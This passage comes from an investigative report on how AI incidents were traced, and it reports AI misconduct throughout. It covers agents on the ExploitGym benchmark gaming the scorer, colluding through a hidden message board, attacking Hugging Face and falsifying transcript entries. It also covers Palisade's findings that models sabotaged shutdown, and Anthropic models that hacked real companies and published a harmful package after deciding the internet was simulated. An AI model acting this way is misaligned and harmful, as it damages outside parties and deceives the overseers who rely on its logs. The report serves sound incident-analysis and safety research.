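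With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed many more mentions of creatures, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, roughly 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, so the prompt alone might have explained the use of creature words such as "goblin" and "gremlin". To check whether training played a part, researchers used Codex to compare answers that contained creature words with answers to the same training task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin". The researchers also tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same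 proportion, although only answers written under the prompt had earned the reward.

OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model. It suspects a feedback loop, in which answers containing goblins became examples for later training and made the words more common still. A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 found many goblins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

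The evidence that the reward caused the behaviour is good, though OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without that reward. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, so that personality's prompt can't explain the increase. OpenAI has since removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to instruct it not to talk about goblins in Codex.

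The researchers had an advantage over the people investigating GPT-4o's flattery, because a simple word search can find goblins in answers, rewards and training data. Flattery takes many forms, so measuring it requires someone to decide what counts as flattery.

### Forgetful sessions in Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for about six weeks that it had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traces these problems to three changes in the product, which did not affect the underlying models.

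One of the three changes was a deliberate choice. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. Its own tests had shown only a slight loss of quality. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7. On April 16, after weeks of testing had shown no harm, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. They removed the line on April 20.

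The March 26 change contained a bug. To save money when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once. Instead it did so on every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.

Anthropic's staff couldn't reproduce the problem at first because they weren't using quite the same product as their customers. An internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week. The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews. When Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code and the related code, the model found the bug, though Opus 4.6 didn't. Anthropic now requires more staff to use the public version.

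### User complaints as a way of detecting faults

User reports were important in all these cases. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reports that xAI thanked the "millions of users on X" for helping it to identify problems quickly. Anthropic said that specific, reproducible examples from users had made its fixes possible. But complaints are hard to use as evidence, because some users are always unhappy, and a rumour that a model has got worse will make others look for signs of it.

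By October 2025, public complaints about OpenAI's Codex were increasing, although the Codex team's own usage and main statistics showed nothing wrong. The team added a feedback command that linked each report to the conversation and to the exact hardware that handled it. It moved all OpenAI employees to the setup that customers had, and removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn a function on for only some users). A small squad then spent a working week thinking up possible causes and testing them one at a time.

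The squad found several small faults, including some older hardware that performed slightly worse and the language-switching bug, which affected under 0.25% of sessions. It found no single large cause. The team still published the result, which was useful because users learned which suspicions the team had tested and rejected.

In January 2026 an outside developer, John Zachary Fitch, worked out why OpenAI's Codex was very slow on certain machines. Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* explains that a security feature released on October 1 removed settings that tell programs where to find fast mathematical software. Programs that Codex ran then switched to slow substitutes without any error message. The logs held no trace of the change because the feature ran before logging started. Fitch compared the settings inside and outside Codex, found the responsible change in the code and reported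 it, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. In one test the correction cut the running time from 2.71 seconds to 0.24. Fitch's page is partly an advertisement for Fitch's skills, but OpenAI's release notes also credit the investigation.

| Fault | How users experienced it | Time before removal |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's extra instructions | Praise for Hitler in public posts | 16 hours |
| GPT-4o's April update | Flattery, which many users mocked online | 5 days |
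| Claude Code's deleted reasoning | Forgetfulness, only in sessions that had been idle | 15 days |
| Claude's misrouted requests | Worse answers, at first to 0.8% of requests | 30 days |
| Codex's missing settings | Slow calculations on some machines | 100 days |
| Goblins | A harmless word that appeared too often | More than 5 months |

How long a fault lasted seems to have depended mostly on how visible and shocking the behaviour was, and much less on how hard it was to fix. Faults that are hard to notice and affect few people can last for months even when the repair takes a day. The table probably understates this, because unnoticed faults have no post-mortems.

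### What companies leave out

Companies choose which incidents to explain in detail. OpenAI explained the goblins only after Wired had revealed the instruction that told Codex not to mention them, as Roth of The Verge noted. When GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, posted a few sentences on social media, which Willison (2026) quotes. Sottiaux wrote that the deletions mostly happened when people ran Codex with full access and no sandbox, and that the model would try to redefine the setting that points to the user's home folder, make "an honest mistake" and delete the folder itself. Users can learn from this how to protect themselves, but Sottiaux gave no count of the cases, and readers can't check the claim that the mistake was honest.

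Even a long post-mortem can leave out basic facts. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that it had fully documented the causes of the Claude Code problems, but its post-mortem omits the number of users affected. Companies also write post-mortems after they have found the cause, so readers seldom learn which wrong explanations the engineers pursued first. The Codex team's list of rejected causes is an exception.

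OpenAI's two posts on GPT-4o describe the version it restored as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, from late March, was also too flattering, and that OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Someone who read only the two posts would probably think the rollback had ended the problem.

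## Reconstructing the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a secret string, the flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and they posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days. Many of their tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and the agents worked together to fool the benchmark's scorer. On July 11 they began attacking Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, and they gained control of some of the company's servers and access to private data. Around 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol,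 which is publicly available.

Companies usually investigate such incidents themselves. OpenAI did so here, but it also let in outsiders while its own inquiry was still running. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found and, in unusual detail, how they found it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six unpaid days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did and in what order, what reasons the agents wrote down, and whether they tried to hide anything. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

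### More evidence on each visit

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The investigators arrived on the evening of July 29 and began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and 150,000 entries from the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and then, late on the last day, a copy of all 1.2 million entries on the board. In their August 1 draft, the investigators said they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how OpenAI had assembled the data or how much was missing.

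OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and 6, partly to answer those questions. Its staff had found the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Transcripts found that way probably overrepresent the attack relative to the days before it, when the agents were developing the projects that led to it.

The investigators then estimated how much of the agents' activity was missing from their transcripts. They took 100 messages from the board at random, 15 of which concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then ran a similar test on about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

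On August 3 the investigators had offered OpenAI a choice between collecting fuller data and publishing sooner with a warning about the gaps, and OpenAI had chosen the faster option. Once it had a figure for how much was missing, OpenAI collected a fuller set and invited the investigators back for August 15 and 16. This time it provided every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that contained the board's address, 1,196 in all.

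| Visit | Transcripts | Share of the agents' activity | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then 285 | Unknown | Very little with confidence |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | Roughly 30% | What kinds of message agents sent and what they wrote about ethics, but not how well they coordinated |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | A little over 90% | Who wrote which message, how the large projects developed, and that some transcripts contained false entries |

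The fuller set showed that PHASEONE, a word that appeared often on the board, was part of the names of two agents with the same task. The investigators had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. One of the two agents had founded the board. The other arrived about ten hours later with a much larger budget and became one of the main organisers, sending about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with this organiser.

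They had also been unsure whether a name on the board always referred to the same agent. Once they could trace almost any message to its author, they found that a name usually did.

Such mistakes are easy to make when reading only the messages, which are strings of capitals and abbreviations. The founder's first call for help ended "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", which meant that nothing else in the program read the output of the flaw it had to use. Other agents seem to have understood such messages at once, probably because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. The investigators could work out what a message meant only by reading the transcript of the agent that wrote it.

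With both sides of the exchanges, the investigators could follow projects over several days. Some projects depended on agents running experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt at the task, because the results would help the others. One agent still had a very large budget when others persuaded it to end its run for such an experiment. The investigators learned of this late in their work and couldn't find out how the experiment went.

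### What OpenAI's researchers could add

The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. These conversations were probably most useful for explaining how the data had been put together, which told the investigators what to ask for next. Several researchers also said that these models had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May. The investigators could hardly have discovered this themselves, since they saw only one transcript from before July 6, but OpenAI confirmed it in a public talk.

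One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained its agents to work together in some settings. An agent with that training might treat a message from an unknown agent as a legitimate instruction. This is a promising lead on the root cause, but the investigators couldn't follow it up because training was outside the scope of their investigation.

The store contained about 20 million files and folders, but the investigators' copy included only the 1.2 million whose names began with the prefix that agents used for messages. They could check the rest only with the help of an OpenAI researcher who had access to it, and they confirmed that it didn't look like deliberate communication.

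Wijk and colleagues describe the researchers, who worked for the company under investigation, as forthcoming, but the investigators could not check most of what the researchers said about training.

### Tracing messages to their authors

In mid-August the investigators repeated the tracing test on their final dataset. An analysis agent had to find the exact action, in any transcript, that had posted each of 100 randomly chosen messages. If it failed, it had to try again by another method. It found the action for 93 messages and a probable author for 6 more. (The appendix lists seven cases of this kind, so one message may have been counted twice.)

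The incomplete matches showed where the transcripts had gaps. Three messages appeared between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after the transcripts of the agents that sent them ended, so those transcripts are probably missing their endings. Two others came from one agent whose sandbox had restarted, which erased part of its transcript and memory. The agent wrote that it could see messages it didn't remember sending.

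Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset wrote well over 95% of the messages. The test alone does not quite support this, since one failure in 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 5%. They estimate that they could see a smaller share of the activity, a little over 90%, because so many transcripts have small gaps.

The test doesn't cover messages that agents exchanged elsewhere, and some agents shared files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication in its package store, and the investigators thought this plausible but didn't examine it closely. Agents might also have altered the board. The transcripts show several attempts to delete or edit messages, none of which worked. But OpenAI copied the board on July 20, after some agents had gained administrator access to the store, so the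 investigators couldn't rule out later changes.

### Rebuilding the missing timestamps

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no times for the steps in between, and OpenAI said it couldn't recover those in the time available. The order of events matters because an agent can only have copied an idea from another agent that had it first.

The investigators estimated the times of the steps themselves. An agent sometimes learns the real time during a run, for example by checking the computer's clock or loading a fresh web page (often through internet access it wasn't supposed to have). The investigators assumed that the steps between two such moments were evenly spaced in time. If an agent saw that it was 14:00 and, 60 steps later, that it was 14:30, they would date the 20th step after the first reading to 14:10.

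To test the method, they removed one known time, estimated it from the times around it, and compared the estimate with the known time. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off.

The typical error is probably larger than in this test. Known times tend to cluster, so most of the removed ones had another known time close by to estimate from, which many ordinary steps lack. The investigators therefore also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. They had estimated the times of ten of these, and those estimates were within a few minutes. They still expect errors of hours in places, especially near the beginning or end of a transcript.

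An error of a few minutes doesn't matter for the broad story, in which hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face over the course of a day. To work out who influenced whom, the investigators also needed the agents' reasoning. One agent set up a personal mailbox on the board on the evening of July 9, and another did so about five hours later. The second agent could have copied the first, but it wrote that it was thinking of introducing a new convention, so it probably came up with the idea independently. Another agent looked at a mailbox about seven minutes after it was created and wrote that it would use the same convention, which is clear evidence of copying.

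### Twelve searches for particular behaviour

To find out how common a behaviour was, the investigators ran "classifier sweeps". GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in sections, listed the entries that showed the behaviour, explained each one, and rated its importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, consulted some of the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions. In July the investigators had searched only 10 to 30 transcripts at a time, but by the end they had run twelve sweeps over the whole dataset.

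The figure of 700 attackers comes from one of these sweeps. Another looked for agents that tried to warn a human about the cheating or the attack. It returned ten cases, of which three to six were real. In all of those, the agent briefly considered raising the alarm but didn't. Some thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone.

The investigators didn't have time to use everything the sweeps produced. They read and used little of the output on large joint projects or on how agents organised themselves into teams. They also read little of the final sweep on evading security checks, so their examples on that subject come from the earlier version they ran on 285 transcripts.

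The numbers also depend on how the investigators defined a behaviour. Their final sweep found that at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used a looser definition, were around 50%. Both figures could be reasonable, but they give very different impressions of how widespread the interest was.

The investigators based their charts of what agents were working on on a separate classification, which they did at the last minute. An analysis agent drew up 56 categories of work, and GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, assigned each message to one. It couldn't reliably distinguish messages about tampering with transcripts from messages about tricking the scorer, so the investigators merged those two categories. They never checked exactly how much surrounding text the model had seen. The charts are probably good enough to show that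 agents shifted their attention to Hugging Face on July 11, because the change was so large, but not to support fine comparisons between categories.

A sweep is easier to trust when it finds something, because a person can read the passage it returns and decide whether the example is real. Wijk and colleagues found only rare, weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people, and they say the sweeps could have missed stronger cases, especially if there were only a few.

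The investigators had good reason to be careful, because agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. A first sweep for deception missed this. After discovering it, the investigators ran a sweep specifically for tampering, which led them to at least 96 transcripts with false entries. That sweep also missed several cases, including one by the agent that had founded the board, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

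All the falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to recognise. The agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the automated scorer, and there was no sign that they wanted to mislead human investigators. A skilful falsification might leave no trace, but Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that this happened, because the tests they found were much less skilful and they would expect to have also found some attempts of intermediate skill.

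The message board also gave investigators some protection against falsified transcripts. Agents that falsified their own transcripts didn't change their board posts by doing so, so investigators can compare the two records. This works for messages and files, but it can't show whether a command really ran as recorded if the agent never mentioned it on the board.

### Relying on analysis agents

The investigators couldn't have read all 1,300 transcripts themselves, since many ran to several million tokens. Even if the average were only one million, a person reading at a normal pace for eight hours every working day would need more than 30 years. The investigators therefore gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed further agents of their own. OpenAI supplied free credits, of which the investigators used roughly $400,000, and raised the limit on how much text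 they could process per minute tenfold. The model's safety filters interfered with the work at first, so OpenAI also gave them access to a version without the filters for hacking.

The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. Much of the writing was hard to follow, and it often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators read many messages and transcript excerpts, but analysis agents had usually chosen the excerpts. Checking was slow because the messages and the agents' explanations of them were hard to understand without a lot of context. The investigators largely had to accept what the agents told them.

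The investigators caught several errors, some of them late. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent free to look for anything interesting made many wrong claims, though it also found some real examples of conflict between agents. The investigators couldn't go back to the transcripts when they added details to the report away from OpenAI's offices. In one story, an agent agrees to an experiment that will probably end its chances. The investigators couldn't confirm that the experiment went ahead, because the analysis agent hadn't made clear whether it had checked.

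Other problems were matters of judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent in the attack used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and labelled it harmless diagnostics. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode never made clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the write-up, and it suggested the first agent had perhaps made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

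Reading a thousand transcripts doesn't remove a bias like this, which would make the whole record look more innocent than it was. The investigators warn that the examples they received may be too charitable. They also suspect that the agents exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the fuller set were its own. Wijk and colleagues never caught it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have, and they worry that reading about agents colluding could make a model more likely to do the same. Ordinary unreliability seems more likely to explain the errors they found, since a model has nothing to gain from leaving data out of a chart. But the same flaws in judgement that led it to join the board may have made it judge the other agents' reasons leniently. In OpenAI's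 exercise, GPT-6.2 Astra similarly missed more of a related model's violations when it could read that model's reasoning.

A model from another company might not have shared these flaws, but OpenAI would then have had to show a competitor its models' unedited reasoning. The investigators could also measure how often the agents miss misconduct by hiding a few transcripts known to contain it among the real ones and counting how many the agents report, as in an auditing game.

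Wijk and colleagues think that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. They are less sure of their conclusions than they would be for a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand. They also say that without the agents, an investigation on this scale would have been completely infeasible in the time they had.

### How firm the finding on motive is

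The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face chiefly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Within hours of the board's founding, the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But some had read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw.

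In fact, OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check, so they could have submitted the flag and received full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to get around the check they imagined, and some hoped that Hugging Face might hold records of other runs, or even part of the scorer.

To estimate how common each motive was, the investigators had analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents arrived.

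| Reason that appeared in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or systems the whole group could use | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

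Most agents had several reasons, and at least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the two most common ones. When an analysis agent had to choose one main reason for each, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

That split is weak evidence. The investigators had no time to inspect it carefully, and they note that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. A record of another agent's run could show both how the agent had solved the task and how the scorer had judged it. The count also covers only one hour, when the attack was already popular. Agents that joined earlier may have had different reasons. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting for the board.

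The broader conclusion is better supported because it doesn't depend on the count. Agents that already had the flag and were confident that no legitimate solution existed had little reason to look for one. Their belief about the scorer explains why they kept going. That belief also appears in messages on the board, so the investigators didn't have to rely on written reasoning alone.

But nobody has tested this explanation by experiment. An obvious test would be to run the agents again, truthfully tell some of them that only the flag counts, and see whether those agents stop once they have it. The investigators couldn't do this because OpenAI had withdrawn the research model, even from its own staff. Finding out whether the attack would have happened at all would also be harder than resampling a single run, because it would mean recreating a group of agents that influence one another.

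### OpenAI's report of the same day

OpenAI published its own technical report on August 26, the same day the investigators published theirs, along with a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report beforehand, but OpenAI had seen theirs and says it informed OpenAI's analysis. Agreement between the two reports therefore isn't fully independent confirmation.

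The two accounts agree closely on the order of events. For example, both date the discovery of usable Hugging Face credentials to about 09:40 on July 10. But Wijk and colleagues write that the agent found two working credentials, while OpenAI counts 14. OpenAI also dates the first message on the rebuilt board to about 16:00 on July 8, and Wijk and colleagues date it to about 23:00. The founding agent had made test entries for hours before it asked for help, so OpenAI may have counted one of those as the first message.

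The technical report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The blog post also calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver", but adds that reasoning about the scorer led many agents to continue even though they had found the correct flag days before. The search for solutions may explain why agents started looking at outside services, and the check they imagined the scorer would make explains why they didn't stop when they had the flag. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) discusses the investigators' findings but still describes the attack as an attempt to obtain the answers.

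The difference affects what to fix. If agents are mainly trying to get the answers, developers should put the answers out of reach. If they are struggling to satisfy a scorer on an impossible task, it would help more to remove such tasks or reward agents for reporting them. OpenAI says it is expanding training that rewards models for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

OpenAI could also investigate questions that outsiders couldn't. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. This is strong evidence that impossible tasks and long runs contributed to the incident, although some of the 198 may be solvable.

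The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve as intended, which is more than the 22% that no OpenAI model had solved. Either the estimate is too high or models had been passing impossible tasks in unintended ways, which OpenAI's scorer wouldn't have detected.

OpenAI also searched the reasoning in millions of earlier runs for the origins of the behaviour. During one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed their environment for things they weren't supposed to use. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, also became more common. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it, and earned a reward. OpenAI concludes that training reinforced such behaviour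 and may have contributed to the July attack.

This is closer to a root cause than anything the outsiders could establish, but the evidence for it is trends and examples. The reports don't describe training a comparable model without the faulty tasks to see whether the behaviour disappears. OpenAI did run a smaller experiment, which tested how often a model breaks into other systems during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model gets the instructions and surrounding software used in its products. This suggests that the setting mattered a great deal, but OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the result doesn't show which made the difference.

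The two reports are hard to reconcile on falsified records. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use a separate record, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they do. Future investigators will need to know, because a monitor that reads the same transcripts could miss what an agent actually did.

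Outsiders can check much less of OpenAI's report. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that, unlike the investigators' report, it contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models. The blog post does quote some. Wijk and colleagues could print only 30 passages word for word and had to paraphrase the rest, but they mark the paraphrases and the words they were unsure how to interpret.

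## Anthropic's 2026 incidents: searching the records and re-running the cases

Nobody could re-run the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had withdrawn the model that carried out most of it. Anthropic still had the models involved in its own 2026 incidents, so it could change their inputs and run them again. The method is easier to follow in a smaller dispute from 2025.

### Models that resisted shutdown

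Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, gave models a simple task and warned them that their machine might shut down before they finished. In September 2025 it reported that several leading models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so they could keep working. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, the published study, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that does this might be trying to preserve itself, or it might have treated finishing the task as its main instruction.

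In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested the two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They read the model's reasoning and concluded that it was trying to complete what it saw as its primary goal. They then stated in the prompt that complying with a shutdown took priority, and the model stopped resisting.

Palisade had also tried clearer wording. The strongest version told the model that it must allow the shutdown and that this took priority over any other instruction. Clearer wording reduced the resistance but didn't always end it in OpenAI's reasoning models. Palisade replied to Google DeepMind that it had never claimed the models wanted to survive, and agreed that a drive to complete tasks explained much of the behaviour.

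They still disagree about whether the models were confused. Google DeepMind's result shows that Gemini stops resisting when it is given a clear instruction, but not that it had misunderstood the vaguer one. An employee who ignores a polite request and obeys a direct order may have understood both. To find out whether a model misunderstood, a researcher would also have to ask it what it thought the instruction required at the moment it disobeyed.

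The models Palisade tested were also less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, although developers usually expect models to give the system prompt priority. An investigator who clarified the instruction in only one place might have reached the wrong conclusion.

The shutdown experiment is small enough that BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, gave a participant one week to try to replicate it. Anthropic's incidents were much harder to reproduce because the company first had to find them, and each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

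### Seven runs in 481 million

Anthropic began searching its capture-the-flag exercises on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and bring back a hidden piece of text. By the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, which involved six of 141,006 runs, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, while assembling transcripts for METR's independent investigation, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of them, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

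Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of agents that had worked for other agents. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as severe.

The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. At that rate, even a very accurate scan would produce mostly false alarms. A scan that wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless transcripts would produce about 48,000 of them. Even if it also caught all seven bad runs, only about one flagged transcript in 6,900 would be from an incident. A person who needed five minutes to dismiss each false alarm would spend about 4,000 hours on them, or two years of full-time work.

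Narrowing the search first keeps the number of false alarms manageable. At the same error rate, 9.2 million transcripts would produce about 920 false alarms, which one person could check in two weeks. July's 141,006 runs would produce 14 false alarms alongside the six real cases. However, nobody sees the transcripts that the first scan discards. Looking for network addresses is a sensible way to find break-ins into outside systems, but it could miss a run that did harm without leaving an address in the transcript.

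The larger search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that it misses few. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew about these cases when it designed the search, so it probably knew what to look for. Anthropic could measure the miss rate better by planting staged break-ins among the transcripts.

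Another risk of using Claude as a reviewer is that it may accept an agent's justification for its actions. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, which also uses a Claude model, on the transcript of the most serious incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions because it accepted the agent's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reviewer in the large search did find this incident, but it might have accepted similar reasoning in another transcript. Searching the 9.2 million transcripts again with the reasoning hidden would be a reasonable precaution.

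### What the models did

All four incidents happened in exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. None of the instructions specified which systems were off limits. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that stop Anthropic's released models from hacking.

| Model | How it came to leave the exercise | What it did | What it wrote about the target |
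|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It couldn't find the flag, and came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Took user data and, in at least one run, deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It settled on a plan that involved PyPI, the public registry for Python software | Published a harmful package that 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database | Simulated |
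| An unreleased research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into a system next to its target on the network, then stopped when it recognised a real company | A replica of the internet, until it recognised the company |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable and couldn't end the task | Got into an outside system and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise |

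In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the scaffolding around the model.) Anthropic argued that the models had been told they were offline and had, perhaps reasonably, mistaken real systems for part of the simulation. It was also encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

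The transcripts gave some support to this diagnosis. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise some genuine security certificates and partly because the date was in 2026. A model trained mostly on older text might sincerely find that date suspicious.

But Mythos 5 could have written the same things if it had been looking for an excuse to continue. To tell an honest mistake from an excuse, Anthropic questioned the models, showed them the evidence without its context, and ran them again with the evidence changed.

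### Asking the models what they believed

Researchers questioned a model by cutting its transcript off at a chosen point and inserting a message from a person, so the model could still draw on its earlier text.

Investigators asked the early Opus 4.6 what machines it was dealing with. In 79% of answers, it said they had been built for the exercise. In the other 21%, it said they belonged to a real third party that had an arrangement with the organisers. It always claimed to have permission. These answers match its reasoning during the run, 87% of which treated the machines as part of the exercise, so the model probably didn't invent the belief for the questioner. That doesn't make the belief reasonable, since in a few places the model had considered that the machines might belong to an unrelated third party and carried on.

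Opus 4.7 said in 89% of answers that the company was real, and in 75% that it had permission to access the company's system. When researchers then asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model admitted every time that it had none. This may not tell us much about what it believed beforehand, because the follow-up strongly hints at the right answer. It does show that the model could work out the problem when someone raised it, although it almost never raised the problem itself during the attack.

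Soon after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers. About 180 actions later, the figure had fallen to around 15%, and it was near zero when the model published the package, even though the model had by then seen more evidence that the internet was real.

The model's answers also depended on how researchers asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when researchers told it the answer was a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. Anthropic points out that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of what the model believed. The model may have had no settled belief and answered however the latest question suggested.

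### Showing the evidence without the history

Researchers also showed each tool result that Mythos 5 had received to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described only three results, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the rest were real.

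Some of this gap is justified, because the copies hadn't read the instruction that there was no internet access, and that instruction gave Mythos 5 a reason to interpret realistic evidence differently. But a careful agent would have trusted the instruction less as contrary evidence accumulated, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

The research model ran such tests and wrote roughly 50,000 tokens of reasoning about them. It treated 31% of the evidence from this period as a sign that the internet was real, while a separate copy judged 66% of the same evidence that way. When researchers replayed the period, the model again concluded in 75% of runs that the internet was simulated, so the original mistake wasn't due to chance.

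### Changing the evidence

These comparisons show that the models read the evidence badly, but not whether their reading affected what they did. To test this, the researchers edited the transcripts and resampled. They treated what each model had written about its target as a possible reason for continuing, and worked out which edit should make the model stop if that were its real reason.

Opus 4.7 had written that the company was real but part of the exercise. If that was why it went ahead, more evidence that the company was real should not change its behaviour, but evidence that access was forbidden should.

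| What researchers added | Runs in which the model used the real company's system | Runs in which it did more than read |
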